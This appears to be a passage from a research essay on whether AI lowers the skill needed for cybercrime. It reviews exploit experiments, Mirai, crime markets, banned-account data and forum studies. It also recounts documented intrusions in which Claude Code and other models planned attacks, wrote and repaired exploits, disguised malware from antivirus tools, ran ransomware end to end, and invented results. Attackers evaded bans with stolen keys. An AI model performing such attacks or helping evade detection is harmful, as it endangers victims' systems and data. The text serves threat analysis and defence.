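This time the researchers used 1,179 machines and 194 modules, including exploits that work only when the victim opens a file or visits a web page. They simulated victims who always did so. Even then, 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, and four modules accounted for more than half of the successes. The Windows module from the first experiment worked in 40 of 53 attempts. The module for EternalBlue, the exploit behind the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, worked in 33 of 236.

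Holm and Rodhe also trained statistical models to predict which attempts would succeed. In the best model, the two strongest predictors by far were the length of the exploit's code and the number of target versions it covered. Most of the flaws involved corrupting a program's memory, and a small difference between two machines can change the memory location that the exploit needs to reach. Such an exploit works widely only if its author has prepared it for many versions. The modules that an unskilled person could use were largely those whose authors had already done this work.

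Downloading a tool therefore removed the work of writing an exploit but left much of the difficulty of configuring it. It is harder to say how much, because the experiment used a program in place of real novices. Real beginners might do better, since they can watch a tutorial, ask on a forum, or give up on the servers and try guessing passwords, none of which the experiment allowed. They might also do worse, since the researchers had already scanned the machines, matched the exploits to the flaws, and checked that each target was reachable.

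More seriously, no expert attacked the same machines for comparison. Some attempts must have failed because the scanner had reported flaws that weren't there, and tuning could not have helped with those. Others may have needed only one changed setting. Without an expert's results, nobody can say how many of the 1,215 failures were of each kind. The range was also not a sample of real networks, although many people had set up its machines for different purposes over more than a decade. All the exploits came from Metasploit, while one public archive held more than 40,000.

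A selective attacker could also do more than the success rate per attempt suggests. An attacker who knew that one module worked three times in four could ignore the others and scan the internet for machines with that flaw. A low success rate also protects the internet much less than it protects an individual machine, because a worm can make an enormous number of attempts with almost no effort. WannaCry did great damage this way with an exploit that mostly failed in the laboratory.

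### Renting instead of learning

Sellers of crime services removed more of the setup by keeping control of the tools themselves. An exploit kit handles the whole attack on people browsing the web, from identifying vulnerable visitors to installing malicious software on their computers. The seller maintains the kit and adds exploits, and the customer rents access. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) studied this trade from inside a Russian market that was a source of well-known kits.

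| | Kit rental, three weeks | Standalone exploit package |
|---|---|---|
| Median price | $400 | $3,000 |
| Highest price | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Median age of exploits when first offered | 294 days | 75 days |
| Price trend | falling | rising |

Kits were therefore cheaper and slightly more dated than other products on the market. Advertisements for them drew about ten times as many replies as those for other packages, but only a few sellers offered them, because customers had to trust a seller for the length of the contract. In the fixed-cost model, the customer had replaced a large setup cost with a modest fee.

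The market lowered the technical barrier to attacks only for people who could gain admission as well as pay the fee. After Russian police arrested a prominent member in 2013, the market expelled inactive members. Newcomers then needed either a trusted member to vouch for them or a reputation among Russian hackers. Allodi, who had no contacts inside, needed more than six months of activity in related communities to get back in. A teenager with $400 and no Russian would have struggled to join, or would have found one of the many other markets where, as Allodi notes, would-be criminals mostly get cheated.

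Booters, which rented out denial-of-service attacks, required even less of their customers, who only had to name a target and pay. The operator handled the hijacked machines, the software and the repairs. AI could hardly lower the skill required any further, so to add to the risk it would have to make the service cheaper, easier to find or harder to stop.

Ransomware sold as a service became a major business in the late 2010s. Developers supplied the program that locks the files, and often a site for negotiation and payment. Their customers, known as affiliates, broke into victims' networks and shared the ransom with them. Affiliates no longer had to write reliable encryption software or build a payment system, but they still had to break in, or buy access from somebody who had, and find their way around a company's network. The hardest technical part often stayed with the affiliate, despite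 fears that anyone could now run a ransomware business. Attack totals don't measure how many new people the model brought in, because cryptocurrency and larger ransoms were attracting experienced criminals during the same years.

### Mirai before and after its release

The Mirai malware took over cheap internet-connected devices, mainly cameras, video recorders and home routers, and used them to flood targets with traffic. It logged in to them by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. On 30 September 2016 someone posted its source code on a hacking forum, where anyone could copy it.

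*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, covers the botnet's activity from August 2016 to February 2017. Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September and had already hit the journalist Brian Krebs's website with one of the largest floods of traffic on record. After Mirai's source code was released, the researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but many were clearly rivals. Mirai's code removed competing infections from the devices it captured, and 47 of the 484 control-server addresses came under attack from Mirai.

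On 21 October, one of the new groups attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The attack disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other sites, though its timing and the other targets suggest that the attacker was aiming at gaming services. This group appears to have been the largest by the researchers' rough measure, yet there was no sign that it had developed its software further. Another group, which kept adding passwords to its software, ranked only 19th. Copying the code and running it largely unchanged was enough to cause one of the best-known internet failures of the decade.

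More operators did not mean more captured devices, however. Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016) reported in mid-October that copycats had more than doubled the botnet, the network of captured devices. But Antonakakis and colleagues, who counted the devices scanning for new victims each hour, describe only one jump of that size, in late November. A variant had begun to exploit a flaw in home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000. A telecoms company soon patched its routers, and by the end of February about 100,000 devices remained. The new exploit had added far more devices than the previous eight weeks of copying, when most of the copycats were competing for the same cameras.

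The release's effect on the number of attacks is less clear. The researchers recorded 15,194 attacks between 27 September and the end of February, but they began counting only three days before the release, so they have almost no earlier data for comparison.

Anyone copying Mirai still had to rent servers and get the control system running. But the problem that defeated Holm and Sommestad's exploits hardly arose. A factory password works whatever the layout of a device's memory, and Mirai's software identified the type of device it had entered and sent the matching version. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute part of Mirai's success to this simplicity, which let it infect many kinds of hardware.

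### Does publishing exploit code cause more attacks?

Mirai's code was a complete criminal system. Most published exploits are closer to laboratory demonstrations, and the evidence on their effect is mixed.

The best evidence for an effect comes from a 2014 study by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, which Holm and Rodhe summarise. Allodi and Massacci compared rules for choosing which flaws to patch by how well each would have covered the flaws that attackers actually used, according to Symantec's records. Patching by official severity score reduced risk by about 4%, no better than choosing at random. Patching flaws with public exploit code reduced it by up to 45%, and patching those in exploit kits by up to 80%. Attackers favoured flaws with public exploit code, and favoured those in exploit kits even more, as one would expect if setup work was holding them back.

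Allodi later found a similar pattern in prices. The odds that Symantec saw large-scale attacks on a flaw halved when the price of its exploit doubled, and they doubled when discussion of the exploit in the market doubled.

But these are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Researchers tend to publish code for important flaws, and kit sellers choose exploits that they expect to work on many people, so criminals might have attacked the same flaws anyway. A convincing test would compare similar flaws whose code became public or stayed private for reasons unrelated to their value to attackers.

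Other evidence suggests that publication often changes little. Attackers use only around 15% of disclosed flaws, according to estimates Allodi cites, and a tenth of flaws attract about 90% of attacks. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) found in Symantec's data that the expected number of attacks on a flaw reflects a trade-off between how hard it is to exploit and how much an attacker gains. Making the code public doesn't help attackers much if the exploit remains difficult or the reward is small. The bursts of attacks that Ramirez-Silva and Dacier observed suggest, despite the problems with their filter, that where publication did raise attacks, the rise could be over in two days.

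These findings are compatible if publication mainly speeds up people who could already use the code, while packaging leads to most of the attacks. This remains a guess because none of the studies counted individual attackers.

### What carries over to AI

If AI tools follow the same course, predictions of harm made in the week of a release will be unreliable, and the number of people with access to a model will be a poor measure of how many can attack with it. Many newcomers will target the same easy victims, as Mirai's copycats did. AI will also compete with paid services that already do the setup, and with the pre-made scripts that low-skilled forum users still found more useful than AI coding tools. Most of the people AI newly enables will probably be those who lacked the money, contacts or patience for the older options.

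Attack scripts differ from AI agents when something goes wrong. A fixed script run against the wrong version of its target stops or continues without effect. Even the decision paths that CERT described in 2002 could cover only situations a programmer had thought of. An agent can work out what went wrong and try again. Before AI, unskilled people succeeded mostly with attacks that needed no tuning, such as floods, email worms and logging in with factory passwords. An agent that can tune attacks could help them compromise servers like those that resisted nearly all of Holm and Sommestad's attempts. How much it would help depends on how many of those failed attempts could have been fixed, which their experiment can't show.

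Trial and error is also risky on a live target, because failed attempts can alert the victim or crash the software under attack. According to Holm and Rodhe, this is why attackers generally avoid unreliable exploits. An agent can practise much more freely if its user has a copy of the target's software.

Adaptation would also make the effect harder to measure. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier could search for Metasploit in old records because each module left much the same traces every time. An agent that rewrites its approach after every failure may leave no such consistent traces. However, a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and close their accounts. A developer loses that control by releasing a model for anyone to download, just as nobody could withdraw Mirai once its code was on a forum.

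## Intrusions in which AI did the setup work

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, someone broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGate is a line of firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of an organisation's network and let staff log in from outside. As with Mirai, the attacker got in through weak passwords, and didn't exploit any flaw in the devices. This worked because the owners had left the devices' management pages open to the internet and hadn't required a second login step.

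The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. It describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who used language models from at least two companies throughout the campaign. AWS could describe the methods in unusual detail because the attacker kept attack plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

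### What AI did in the FortiGate campaign

Once inside a device, the attacker downloaded its settings, which contain passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker then logged in to that network and used well-known open-source tools to find other machines and collect more passwords. In several organisations, the attacker obtained a complete copy of the user account database this way. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often do this so that victims can't restore their files, but AWS reports no ransomware.

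AI helped with some parts of the setup much more than with others:

| Part of setup work | What the attacker got from AI |
|---|---|
| Choosing | Attack plans that ranked the possible steps, with time estimates and expected chances of success |
| Installing | Little that AWS describes; the attacker could not compile custom exploits |
| Tuning | Accurate commands for the situation the plan expected, but little help once conditions differed |
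| Connecting | Scripts that sorted stolen settings, passed targets to open-source scanners and collected the results |
| Repairing | Little success; the attacker could not debug exploits that failed |

AI contributed most to connecting the tools. One program took the list of networks from a victim's firewall, sorted them by size, ran a scanner to find their services, and passed the web services to another scanner that looks for known flaws. The code was crude and broke on unusual input, but that hardly matters to an attacker with hundreds of other victims to try. AWS thinks the amount and variety of code would normally point to a well-funded team of developers.

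Exploiting flaws remained hard, and the attacker largely failed at anything beyond "the most straightforward, automated attack paths". According to the notes on the server, attempts failed because the owner had patched the service, the necessary port was closed, or the flaw didn't exist in that version of the operating system. In the final notes on one victim, the attacker called the most important systems "well-protected". When a network was this hard to break into, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

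Better debugging would not have helped with a closed port or a patched service. AWS says this attacker couldn't find another way in. An expert might have, but the notes don't show how often another way existed. The same uncertainty affects Holm and Sommestad's laboratory results.

The figure of 600 devices also measures the easiest part of the campaign. Mirai's operators had captured far more devices without any AI. A language model probably helped more inside the victims' networks, where the attacker had to decide what to do next on unfamiliar systems. AWS doesn't say how many organisations' internal networks the attacker reached.

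### How much the evidence shows about skill

AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The best evidence is the attacker's failed exploits, along with signs that the attacker followed plans without being able to change them. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for step-by-step instructions to reach machines that the existing tools couldn't.

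The quality of the code is weaker evidence of the attacker's skill. AWS points to comments that only repeat function names, and to more effort spent on formatting than on making the program work. These are signs that a model wrote the code and nobody tidied it up, but a skilled programmer in a hurry might also have left it that way. A skilled attacker could also have carelessly left the server open. And a work-averse attacker like those Allodi and colleagues describe would abandon difficult targets at any level of skill, because so many easy ones were available.

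There is also no record of what this person could do before using AI. AWS accepts that they could run standard attack tools, and they could probably already do that without AI. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about people who can't get such tools working at all.

AWS credits the attacker with generating the entire toolkit with AI, but some of the software that connected the models to the tools may have been ready-made. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, later examined an address that AWS had published and found a program called CyberStrikeAI running on it. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* describes the program as a free, open-source harness that connects language models to more than 100 security tools. Traffic records also showed the same server communicating with FortiGate devices. Neither company establishes how much of the campaign ran through the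 harness.

This was mostly a fall in the configuration barrier, judging by the expert and tool tests. An expert with the same tools could have broken into any one of these networks, although it is less clear that one expert could have broken into as many in five weeks. The interface test is inconclusive because nobody knows how the attacker would have done with the same models in a different harness, or without one.

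### GTG-1002 and its harness

A much more capable group had already used AI with similar tools. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed people using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002.

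The group relied almost entirely on open-source tools that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. It built a harness in which a central program split each attack into small jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude, tracked what they found and moved the attack to its next stage. The copies operated the tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Anthropic describes the group's development work as "integration rather than novel capabilities".

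This harness left the operators little to do during an attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That share covers running the attacks and apparently leaves out building the harness. Building it counts as setup cost (F in the profit formula), and people with considerable expertise must have done it in advance.

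Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Professionals can do that, but a novice with the same harness might have spent days following up break-ins that Claude had falsely reported.

GTG-1002 could presumably have carried out these intrusions by hand, though more slowly, so the campaign is not evidence that less skilled people could now do the same. The result of the tool test is mixed because the group's tools already existed but Claude wrote some of the exploits. On the interface test, other customers could also use Claude Code, but they didn't have the group's harness. Anthropic did not try the attacks without the harness, but the *Incalmo* trials, which used a similar division of labour, suggest that it made a large difference.

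Both attackers could download their tools for free. In the FortiGate campaign, rough scripts connected the tools, and the attacker got stuck when something unexpected happened. GTG-1002 had built its expertise into the harness once and could then reuse it on every target. The skilled setup work still took place, but earlier and in a form that other people could copy. In a related finding from 832 banned accounts, Anthropic concluded that orchestration had replaced technical skill as what separated high-risk users from low-risk ones.

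### When the harness comes ready-made

One developer can build a public harness that everyone else can download, as Metasploit did for exploits. CyberStrikeAI's developer first posted it in November 2025, the month Anthropic described GTG-1002. Team Cymru saw few computers running it at first, but counted 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026, many of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. These addresses don't necessarily represent 21 attackers, because one person can use several addresses and some users may have had permission to test their targets with the program, which its developer presents as a security-testing platform.

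Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted GTG-1002's way of operating. Anyone can now download public frameworks that provide much of the same harness.

One of the report's examples involves people Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. After breaking into a software provider, one of them copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In intrusions like these, the operator often doesn't understand the victim's systems and leaves the details to the agent, including the tuning that the FortiGate attacker couldn't manage a few months earlier.

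Someone who downloads a harness still has to install it, connect its tools and get access to a model that will do the work. A coding agent can help with the installation. AI companies close the accounts of attackers they detect, but some attackers in the September report got access with stolen keys, the codes that let software use a paid model. One of them, described in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) as a lone hacktivist targeting European political parties, kept going for a month this way. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under their names.

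Having a harness doesn't guarantee that its owner can use it well. CyberStrikeAI was on the FortiGate attacker's server in January, but the attacker still couldn't recover from failed exploits. Perhaps they hardly used it, had connected it to a weak model, or had some requests refused by the model. Any of these would limit what a novice gets from downloading the same program.

### An extortionist who wrote instructions for an agent

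In the summer of 2025, before the GTG-1002 campaign came to light, another attacker used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The attacker demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more.

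This attacker ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools already installed. Much of the installation was therefore done before AI was involved. Claude searched thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins, and decided which data to take. It also disguised an existing tool so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it, and tried other disguises when the first ones failed. In a reconstructed session summary in the report, the attacker's requests include repairing attack tools.

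Anthropic uses the case to argue that a complex attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. Yet it also calls this attacker sophisticated, and the evidence supports that description. The attacker already knew enough about how intrusions work to write Claude a guide with preferred methods, target priorities and a seven-step checklist for new networks.

An expert could have carried out each of these break-ins with existing tools, so AI mainly reduced the labour. The disguised software goes a little beyond setup, since Claude also wrote a replacement for part of the tool from scratch, but skilled programmers do that too. The interface probably mattered a good deal, though Anthropic provides no comparison that would confirm this. A chatbot could have suggested the same steps, but the attacker would have had to carry them out on 17 networks.

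### The Mexican government intrusions

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, a start-up, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. It asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to help with one victim, a water utility serving the Monterrey area.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the data that came back. The central tool was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, all built on publicly documented techniques. Claude also wrote a program for controlling hijacked machines, which went from basic to reliable in two days. Dragos estimates that such development took hours instead of the days or weeks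 it used to take.

The tool test is hard to apply here because the methods were public, but Claude wrote a new program to carry them out instead of getting an existing one to work. An expert could also have written that program. AI reduced the skill needed, but more by programming than by doing setup.

Claude also found a server that connected the utility's office network to its industrial equipment, and identified it as a valuable target. The attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of such equipment and no earlier interest in it. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems. A specialist in industrial systems would have known what the server was, so Claude gave the attacker knowledge that specialists already had.

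In the Mexican case that same winter, Claude corrected broken attack tools within hours, so the FortiGate attacker's trouble with debugging can't have come from a general limit of the models then on sale. The FortiGate attacker may have asked for plans and carried them out by hand, which would have left a person to deal with every error, though AWS doesn't say so.

### Ransomware run by an agent

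In late June 2026, an attacker encrypted settings on a company's server and left a ransom note. The security company Sysdig captured the code and named the operator JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) assesses the attack as the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from start to finish.

The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and collected passwords there. It then attacked a separate server using a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020. When it created an administrator account on that server, the login failed. Thirty-one seconds later, the agent sent new code that deleted the account, produced the stored password in a different way and created the account again. The next login worked. Clark counts this speed, the more than 600 pieces of code and the running explanations inside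 them as strong evidence that no person was writing the code.

The extortion was badly done. The agent encrypted 1,342 settings and deleted the originals but never saved the key, so according to Clark the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The software-setup agents in *DeployBench* often stopped too early in a similar way. Failing to save the key may have lost the attacker the ransom, but it made the damage to the victim worse. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. It belongs to a real wallet, and Clark couldn't tell whether the operator had supplied it or the model had reproduced it.

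Clark concludes that the skill needed for ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". That goes further than the evidence, because Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions and doesn't know who wrote them. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026), Clark said that a person had set up the operation, arranged its servers and chosen the victim. The database password also came from somewhere else, probably an earlier break-in. The operator may have been a novice with a good harness or an experienced criminal trying something new.

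An expert could have done all this, because the agent wrote its own code but used known techniques against known flaws. Nobody can apply the interface test without knowing the model or the harness. If the operator was a novice, the earlier objection is strongest in this case, because the agent chose the steps and repaired the failures itself.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that went beyond known flaws and had agents search security products for unknown ones around the clock. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. No tools for those flaws could have existed already, so this case is closer to a capability gain than any of the others, although one of the students had interned at a security company.

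### Who gets caught and who reports it

Investigators discovered several of these intrusions because the attackers were careless. The FortiGate attacker left a server open, and according to daily.dev, Gambit found the Mexican intrusions through unsecured transcripts of the attackers' chats with the models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also traced later intrusions in Mexico and Brazil through exposed servers. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine and protects their files would leave neither an open server nor an account for an AI company to inspect. Careless attackers are therefore likely to be overrepresented among known cases, so AI-assisted crime may look more like the work of amateurs than it is.

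Signs of AI use can also mislead. In the Brazilian case, attackers tried nine numbered versions of one tool within two hours, and Unit 42 took the numbering as a sign that a model was rewriting it. That is plausible, but people numbered their failed attempts before language models existed.

Anthropic can see its own customers' activity, so it may catch people who are careful elsewhere. But it chooses which cases to publish, and says that those in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". A novice who spent a weekend with a model and failed to break in would not make a notable case, and would leave no victim for a security company to investigate.

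The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. AWS and Anthropic sell AI, while Sysdig, Dragos and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks. Gambit had announced $61 million in funding about a week before news of its Mexican findings, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Frightening reports attract customers to security firms, and even an embarrassing report about an AI model advertises what the model can do. Findings that don't help the companies sell their products are more credible, such as Anthropic's account of Claude inventing results and Dragos' statement that AI gave the attacker no new industrial capabilities.

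There is little independent confirmation of these intrusions. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach (SC Media), although Anthropic confirmed that it had banned the accounts involved. Security Boulevard describes the attacker as one hacker, while daily.dev describes a small hacktivist group. Brandefense (2026), another security company, pointed out that the evidence for JADEPUFFER comes from a single vendor's report.

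None of the investigators could observe the same attacker working without AI. AWS believes a campaign as large as the FortiGate one would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That may be right about the work inside the victims' networks. But this attacker could already run standard tools, and nobody knows how much they could have done in those five weeks with ordinary scripts and a list of common passwords.

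## What banned accounts and criminal forums show

Companies tend to publish reports on notable intrusions, and a handful of those can't show what most offenders do with AI. Data on many offenders is a better test of the first two premises, which are that most AI-assisted harm uses methods somebody had already automated, and that setup work used to hold people back. Anthropic keeps records of people it bans for using Claude in cyberattacks, and researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde have studied a very large archive of posts from crime forums. Taken alone, the ban records suggest that AI is changing cybercrime quickly, whereas the forum research suggests that it has changed little so far.

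### What 832 banned users asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. The sample excludes other accounts banned for cyberattacks that year because they lacked enough detail to analyse. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that lists attackers' techniques under 14 stages of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. The accounts yielded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

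| What users wanted help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or evading security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people were preparing for an attack, or at least trying to make a tool for one. Only 54 used Claude to move around inside a network. Most of the intrusions described earlier involved this, so they aren't typical of what people banned by Anthropic were doing.

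The least skilled users asked for nearly as wide a range of help as the most skilled. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this to AI now performing technical tasks for people who couldn't do them. Guru and colleagues add that five years ago, 16 techniques might have pointed to a mature, well-funded operation.

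The figures count what people used Claude for, whether or not it worked, so they are not good evidence that attacks now take less skill. A beginner who tried 16 things and failed at all of them would look much like an expert who succeeded at 16. The way the researchers chose accounts also narrows the gap between beginners and experts, because someone who asked two vague questions and gave up would not have left enough detail to be included. There are no comparable figures from before AI.

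The skill ratings are uncertain too. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, including the expertise required and whether the tools were custom-made. The grade could be too high for someone who pasted in an expert's instructions, or too low for an expert typing in a hurry.

The main difficulty for premise 2 is that the catalogue describes what an attack does to its target, so the same entry can apply whether the user asked Claude to write a program, install an existing one or find out why it had stopped working. The large share of accounts involved in writing malware suggests that much of the help was programming, which isn't setup work as defined here. But nobody has published a count of users who arrived with a tool they couldn't get running.

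### Why the risk scores rose

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- up to 35 points for the user, including intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection
- up to 35 points for how far the model could enable the requested harm, and for the riskiness of the interface
- up to 30 points for actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's automated classifiers and investigators

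The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers see this as a shift towards more dangerous uses, without users having to become more skilled.

Nearly all of the accounts in the "medium or higher" group were rated medium. In an earlier version of the data, covering 11 months, fewer than 1% of accounts were rated high or critical. A modest change in scores can also move many accounts across a threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, raising the average by about 0.6 standard deviations lifts the share above a fixed threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. With a standard deviation of ten points (an invented figure), that would be about six points out of 100.

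The researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. If Anthropic's early detectors mostly caught people who asked openly for malware, and later ones also detected agents working inside somebody's network, the later group of banned accounts would score higher even if users had behaved the same way all year. Changes to the classifiers could also affect the score directly, because their ratings feed into it.

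The model's own ability also adds to the score. If Anthropic released a more capable Claude halfway through the year, the same request from the same person could score higher. That would still be concerning, since the person would be getting more help, but the cause would be a better model rather than a change in who was attacking. Guru and colleagues don't separate these effects.

There is some evidence that behaviour changed too. Observations of users looking for accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The researchers also saw more people of low and moderate skill using Claude during live attacks, but they don't say how many. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. So what people asked for seems to have changed much less than their risk ratings did.

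About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. People who used only the chat window had risk scores similar to those of people who used only coding agents. The interface may still make a difference to an attack, because users chose their own interface and the score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its owner succeeded. The researchers add the score's three parts instead of multiplying them, so that somebody who builds working malware still gets a substantial score when there is no known victim.

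### How common the methods were

The best evidence on known methods comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study of security incidents. It includes an analysis of 793 people Anthropic had banned, from the first 11 months of the same data. Anthropic supplied the records and matched them to the catalogue, so the analysis can't independently confirm Anthropic's findings. Verizon measured how common each technique was and compared the results with its own records of break-ins.

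MITRE, the organisation behind the catalogue, also lists known malicious programs and hacking tools and the techniques each one uses. For each observation in Anthropic's data, Verizon's researchers counted how many listed programs used the same technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one listed program or none.

Common techniques included disguising files and removing traces of an attack, while rare ones included tampering with the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. The researchers concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling methods that defenders already knew how to detect, but warned that this conclusion might be out of date by the time they published it.

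Verizon's own records are a partial check on whether the help made a difference. Phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but its share of actual break-ins was 16%, the same as the year before. Better-written messages may not have fooled more employees. However, the number of phishing break-ins could have risen while their share stayed the same, if other kinds of break-in also increased. The messages could also have fooled more people at home, but the report doesn't cover fraud against individuals.

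Attacks through software flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and their share of actual break-ins rose from 20% to 31%. That rise was not necessarily due to AI, because attackers would have had more openings without AI's help. The typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to patch than in the previous year, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. The break-ins also took place between November 2024 and October 2025, too early to show the effect of later agents.

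### What a known technique can hide

These figures support premise 1, but less strongly than the median of 55 might suggest. Verizon's researchers point out that "rare" techniques are uncommon within the catalogue, not new. All 13,873 observations in the longer study fitted existing entries. The method had no category for new techniques, so the 2.5% can't be used to estimate how often AI does something nobody has done before.

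Many entries are also broad. One covers breaking into a machine by exploiting a service it offers to other computers, whether the flaw is ten years old or was discovered by an AI system that morning. Both attacks would count as the same well-known technique, even though the second could be a capability gain as the term is used here.

A list of techniques also doesn't show how, or how quickly, an attacker combines them. GTG-1002, the spying group that built a harness around Claude Code, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. The catalogue had no entry for an agent that chooses its next step and continues without human input. It also doesn't account for scale, so searching a million stolen mailboxes counts as the same technique as searching one.

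If dozens of programs use a technique, skilled people must have worked out how to do it. A known technique is therefore good evidence for the expert test, at least for a single victim, but weaker evidence for the tool test. Some of the listed programs belong to intelligence services or closed criminal groups, so beginners can't get them. Others are easy to download but would need changes before they worked.

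This may help explain why so many people asked Claude to write malware when similar programs already existed. Some probably couldn't find or run the existing programs. Others may have wanted a new version that antivirus software wouldn't recognise, which would fit with the 64.7% who asked for help disguising files or code. Only the first group faced a setup barrier, and the published figures don't separate the two groups.

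### What forum members did with AI

Crime forums supply much of what the account data lacks, because people there discuss what they are trying to do, what it costs and why it failed. Hughes and colleagues searched their archive for words connected with AI and kept discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. That left 97,895 threads, many of them only loosely relevant because the search words included "model" and "prompt".

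The researchers read about 3,200 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 to cover a range of topics, and a language model picked out 2,603 that seemed to concern AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The language model was supposed to identify threads in which somebody said AI had got them past a barrier, which is close to the evidence needed for premise 3. It flagged 106, but its detailed labels were almost always wrong, so the researchers didn't use them to count such threads.

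In practice, forum members mostly used AI in schemes that earn small sums repeatedly. They generated text to fill websites that carried advertising, wrote e-books to sell, ran fake social media accounts and kept up conversations in romance scams. They also made images, including sexual images of real people. The University of Edinburgh, where one of the researchers works, says that AI was most successful at hiding patterns that defenders look for and at running social media bots for harassment and fraud.

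Coding assistants mainly helped people who could already program. One forum member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading email and couldn't get any of them to do exactly what was needed. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked first time. This is a small example of a configuration barrier, which the model got round by replacing the tools instead of repairing them. The researchers note, however, that successes like this mostly came from members' ordinary jobs and hobbies. Another member warned that people without basic programming knowledge wouldn't know which part of the code had broken and would struggle even to ask for a fix.

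Forum members still relied mostly on ready-made scripts for the attacks themselves. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a language model discovering a new flaw or making remote-control malware harder to detect. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's banned users had wanted help disguising files or code, so many more people seem to have asked for this than got results worth boasting about.

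Chatbots sold for crime were no better. The apparent makers of one well-known product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that people could get equal or better results elsewhere. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around the safeguards on mainstream models were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Models run on people's own computers had fewer restrictions but were slower and less useful. The researchers concluded that safeguards had made AI noticeably harder for beginners to misuse at scale, though determined people could get past them.

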